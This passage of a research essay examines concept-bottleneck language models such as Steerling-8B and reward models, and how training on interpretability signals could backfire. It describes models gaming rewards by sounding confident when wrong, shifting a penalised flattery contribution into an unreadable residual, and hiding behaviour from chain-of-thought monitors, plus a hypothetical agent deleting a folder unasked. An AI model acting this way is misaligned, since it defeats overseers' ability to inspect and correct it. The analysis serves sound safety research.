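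A test on fixed pairs of answers might not reveal the leak. If confident answers in the test set are usually right, the leak raises the reward model's accuracy. But the language model writes new answers during training, and it can learn to sound confident when it is wrong.

Ordinary reward models seem to pick up preferences of this kind. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a language model to write scoring guides that reproduce a reward model's choices. For a reward model based on typical chat users, the guides favoured a confident tone, acceptance of the user's premise, and concrete output even with minor inaccuracies. The guides matched about 76% of the reward model's choices, so they leave much unexplained. Sodhi and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to exaggerate these preferences.

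*reward-lens* (2026) used a more direct method, pushing a Skywork reward model's hidden state along directions for six properties. The directions for agreement and verbosity aligned slightly more closely with the reward than the direction for helpfulness did. Pushing toward either confidence or hedging raised the reward, although the two are nearly opposites, so the directions probably share a component that represents a good answer in general.

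A list of named concepts would let a developer give "agreement" a weight of zero. That would remove the explicit preference for agreement, but the score for "helpfulness" might still partly reward it. To find out whether such an edit works, researchers would have to train a language model on the edited reward and examine its answers. Laguna and colleagues did not train a language model on their reward, and Sodhi and colleagues leave the same test of their scoring guides to future work.

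### The objection to Steerling-8B

The other option is to put the bottleneck in the language model itself, as in Steerling-8B. In a short forum post about Guide Labs' release of the model, the poster objects to training its concept values to match labels. The poster calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", meaning training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it, and thinks it could produce a model that looks interpretable although the displayed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The poster asks specialists for their opinion, but the argument can be made stronger.

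The Atlas labels record what a passage contains. Nobody has labels for why a model chose a word, so a model could match every label and still choose words on some other basis. But training a model to match these labels gives it little incentive to hide anything, because no label penalizes the use of a concept.

A reward based on concepts would create that incentive. Suppose a developer subtracts reward whenever "flattery" contributes to a word. Before training, the logit for "brilliant" gets 3 from "flattery" and 1 from the residual. Training could lower the first contribution to 0 and raise the second to 4. The total would still be 4, so the user would get the same compliment without the penalty being applied. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes similar rewards as future work, so that training can target the concepts a model uses to decide.

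Researchers already use internal signals as rewards in other models. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden state, to predict the reward when a model corrects or retracts a statement. The method caps the probe's reward and penalizes illegible text, which limits how much a model can gain by scoring well on the probe alone.

### How far the reply reaches

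Guide Labs replies that Steerling-8B's concepts enter the output directly. Each concept adds an exact amount to every logit, whereas a probe shows only that information is present in a hidden state. This answers the objection as stated, as long as anyone who edits a concept holds the residual fixed.

The reply does not cover the case in which the compliment moves to the residual. The contributions of 3 before training and 0 afterwards are both exact, but a reader can't learn anything about the flattery from the 0. In a model without a residual or unknown concepts, a named concept, perhaps "enthusiasm", would have to produce the compliment, and a reader would at least see that concept become more active.

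Steerling-8B has some protection against such a move. Since mid-training, its independence loss has also penalised linear correlation between the known concepts and the residual. But if "flattery" is always 0, it can't correlate with the residual, because it doesn't vary. Residual dropout would make the residual unreliable for carrying the compliment, but it does not remove the unknown concepts.

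Having Atlas label the model's new answers during training would help more, because the concept loss would then push the "flattery" value back up whenever an answer contained flattery. Even then, the model could keep the value high but change the concept's vector so that it no longer favoured words such as "brilliant".

Residual dropout also involves a trade-off. With $m = 1$ when the residual is present and $m = 0$ when it is dropped, the final hidden state is

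$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + m\,(h - \hat{k} - \hat{u})$$

When $m = 1$, the known part $\hat{k}$ cancels out. If gradients flow through every term, the reward then affects the concept values only through $h$, from which the model computes them. When $m = 0$, the output depends on the concepts, but the reward can also reshape them directly, as in a jointly trained game policy. More dropout therefore makes the output depend more on the concepts, but also increases the pressure on them to carry unnamed information.

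### Steerling-8B after instruction training

Guide Labs has not tested any of this, because it stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. It used a version of Dolci Instruct without tools. This collection was first used to train the OLMo 3 models. Atlas's labelling model labelled every conversation turn. Guide Labs kept residual dropout and the concept, reconstruction and independence losses, but applied those losses only to the final answer in each example. It left out the steering losses.

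Guide Labs then measured the four concept metrics again, and only the independence loss got worse. The report's text says this loss decreased, but its table and the explanation that follows show that it increased. Guide Labs is unsure of the cause and suggests that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where an answer can differ sharply from the question before it. It gives no score on its steering benchmark for the instruction-trained model.

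The separation between named and unnamed concepts therefore worsened even with fixed examples, labels prepared in advance and no reward. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test because the model would keep producing new text that needs labels.

### From chatbots to agents

There seems to be no published test of a concept bottleneck in a tool-using language agent. Guide Labs mentions agents only as a future application, in which people would monitor an agent's concepts and correct them partway through a task.

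The current concept list would probably be a poor fit because it mostly describes the topics of documents. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. A "file management" concept would be active whether or not the user had asked for the deletion. The agent needs to know whether the user gave permission, and if the list has no concept for that, it has to get the information from somewhere else. Small game policies have the same problem when a missing concept makes two states look alike, but a language agent faces far more kinds of situations.

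Many language models provide another readable channel, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning they write before an answer or action. Developers monitor it for signs of unwanted behaviour, though in 2026 researchers still dispute how reliable it remains under training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects that a chain of thought may give a plausible reason that is not tied to the computation behind the answer. But a chain of thought needs no fixed list of concepts, so an agent can write "the user did not ask for this" even if nobody thought to define that concept. Steerling-8B's concepts offer exact contributions, but only for the properties on its list. With either channel, a reward that penalises what the monitor reads can teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.
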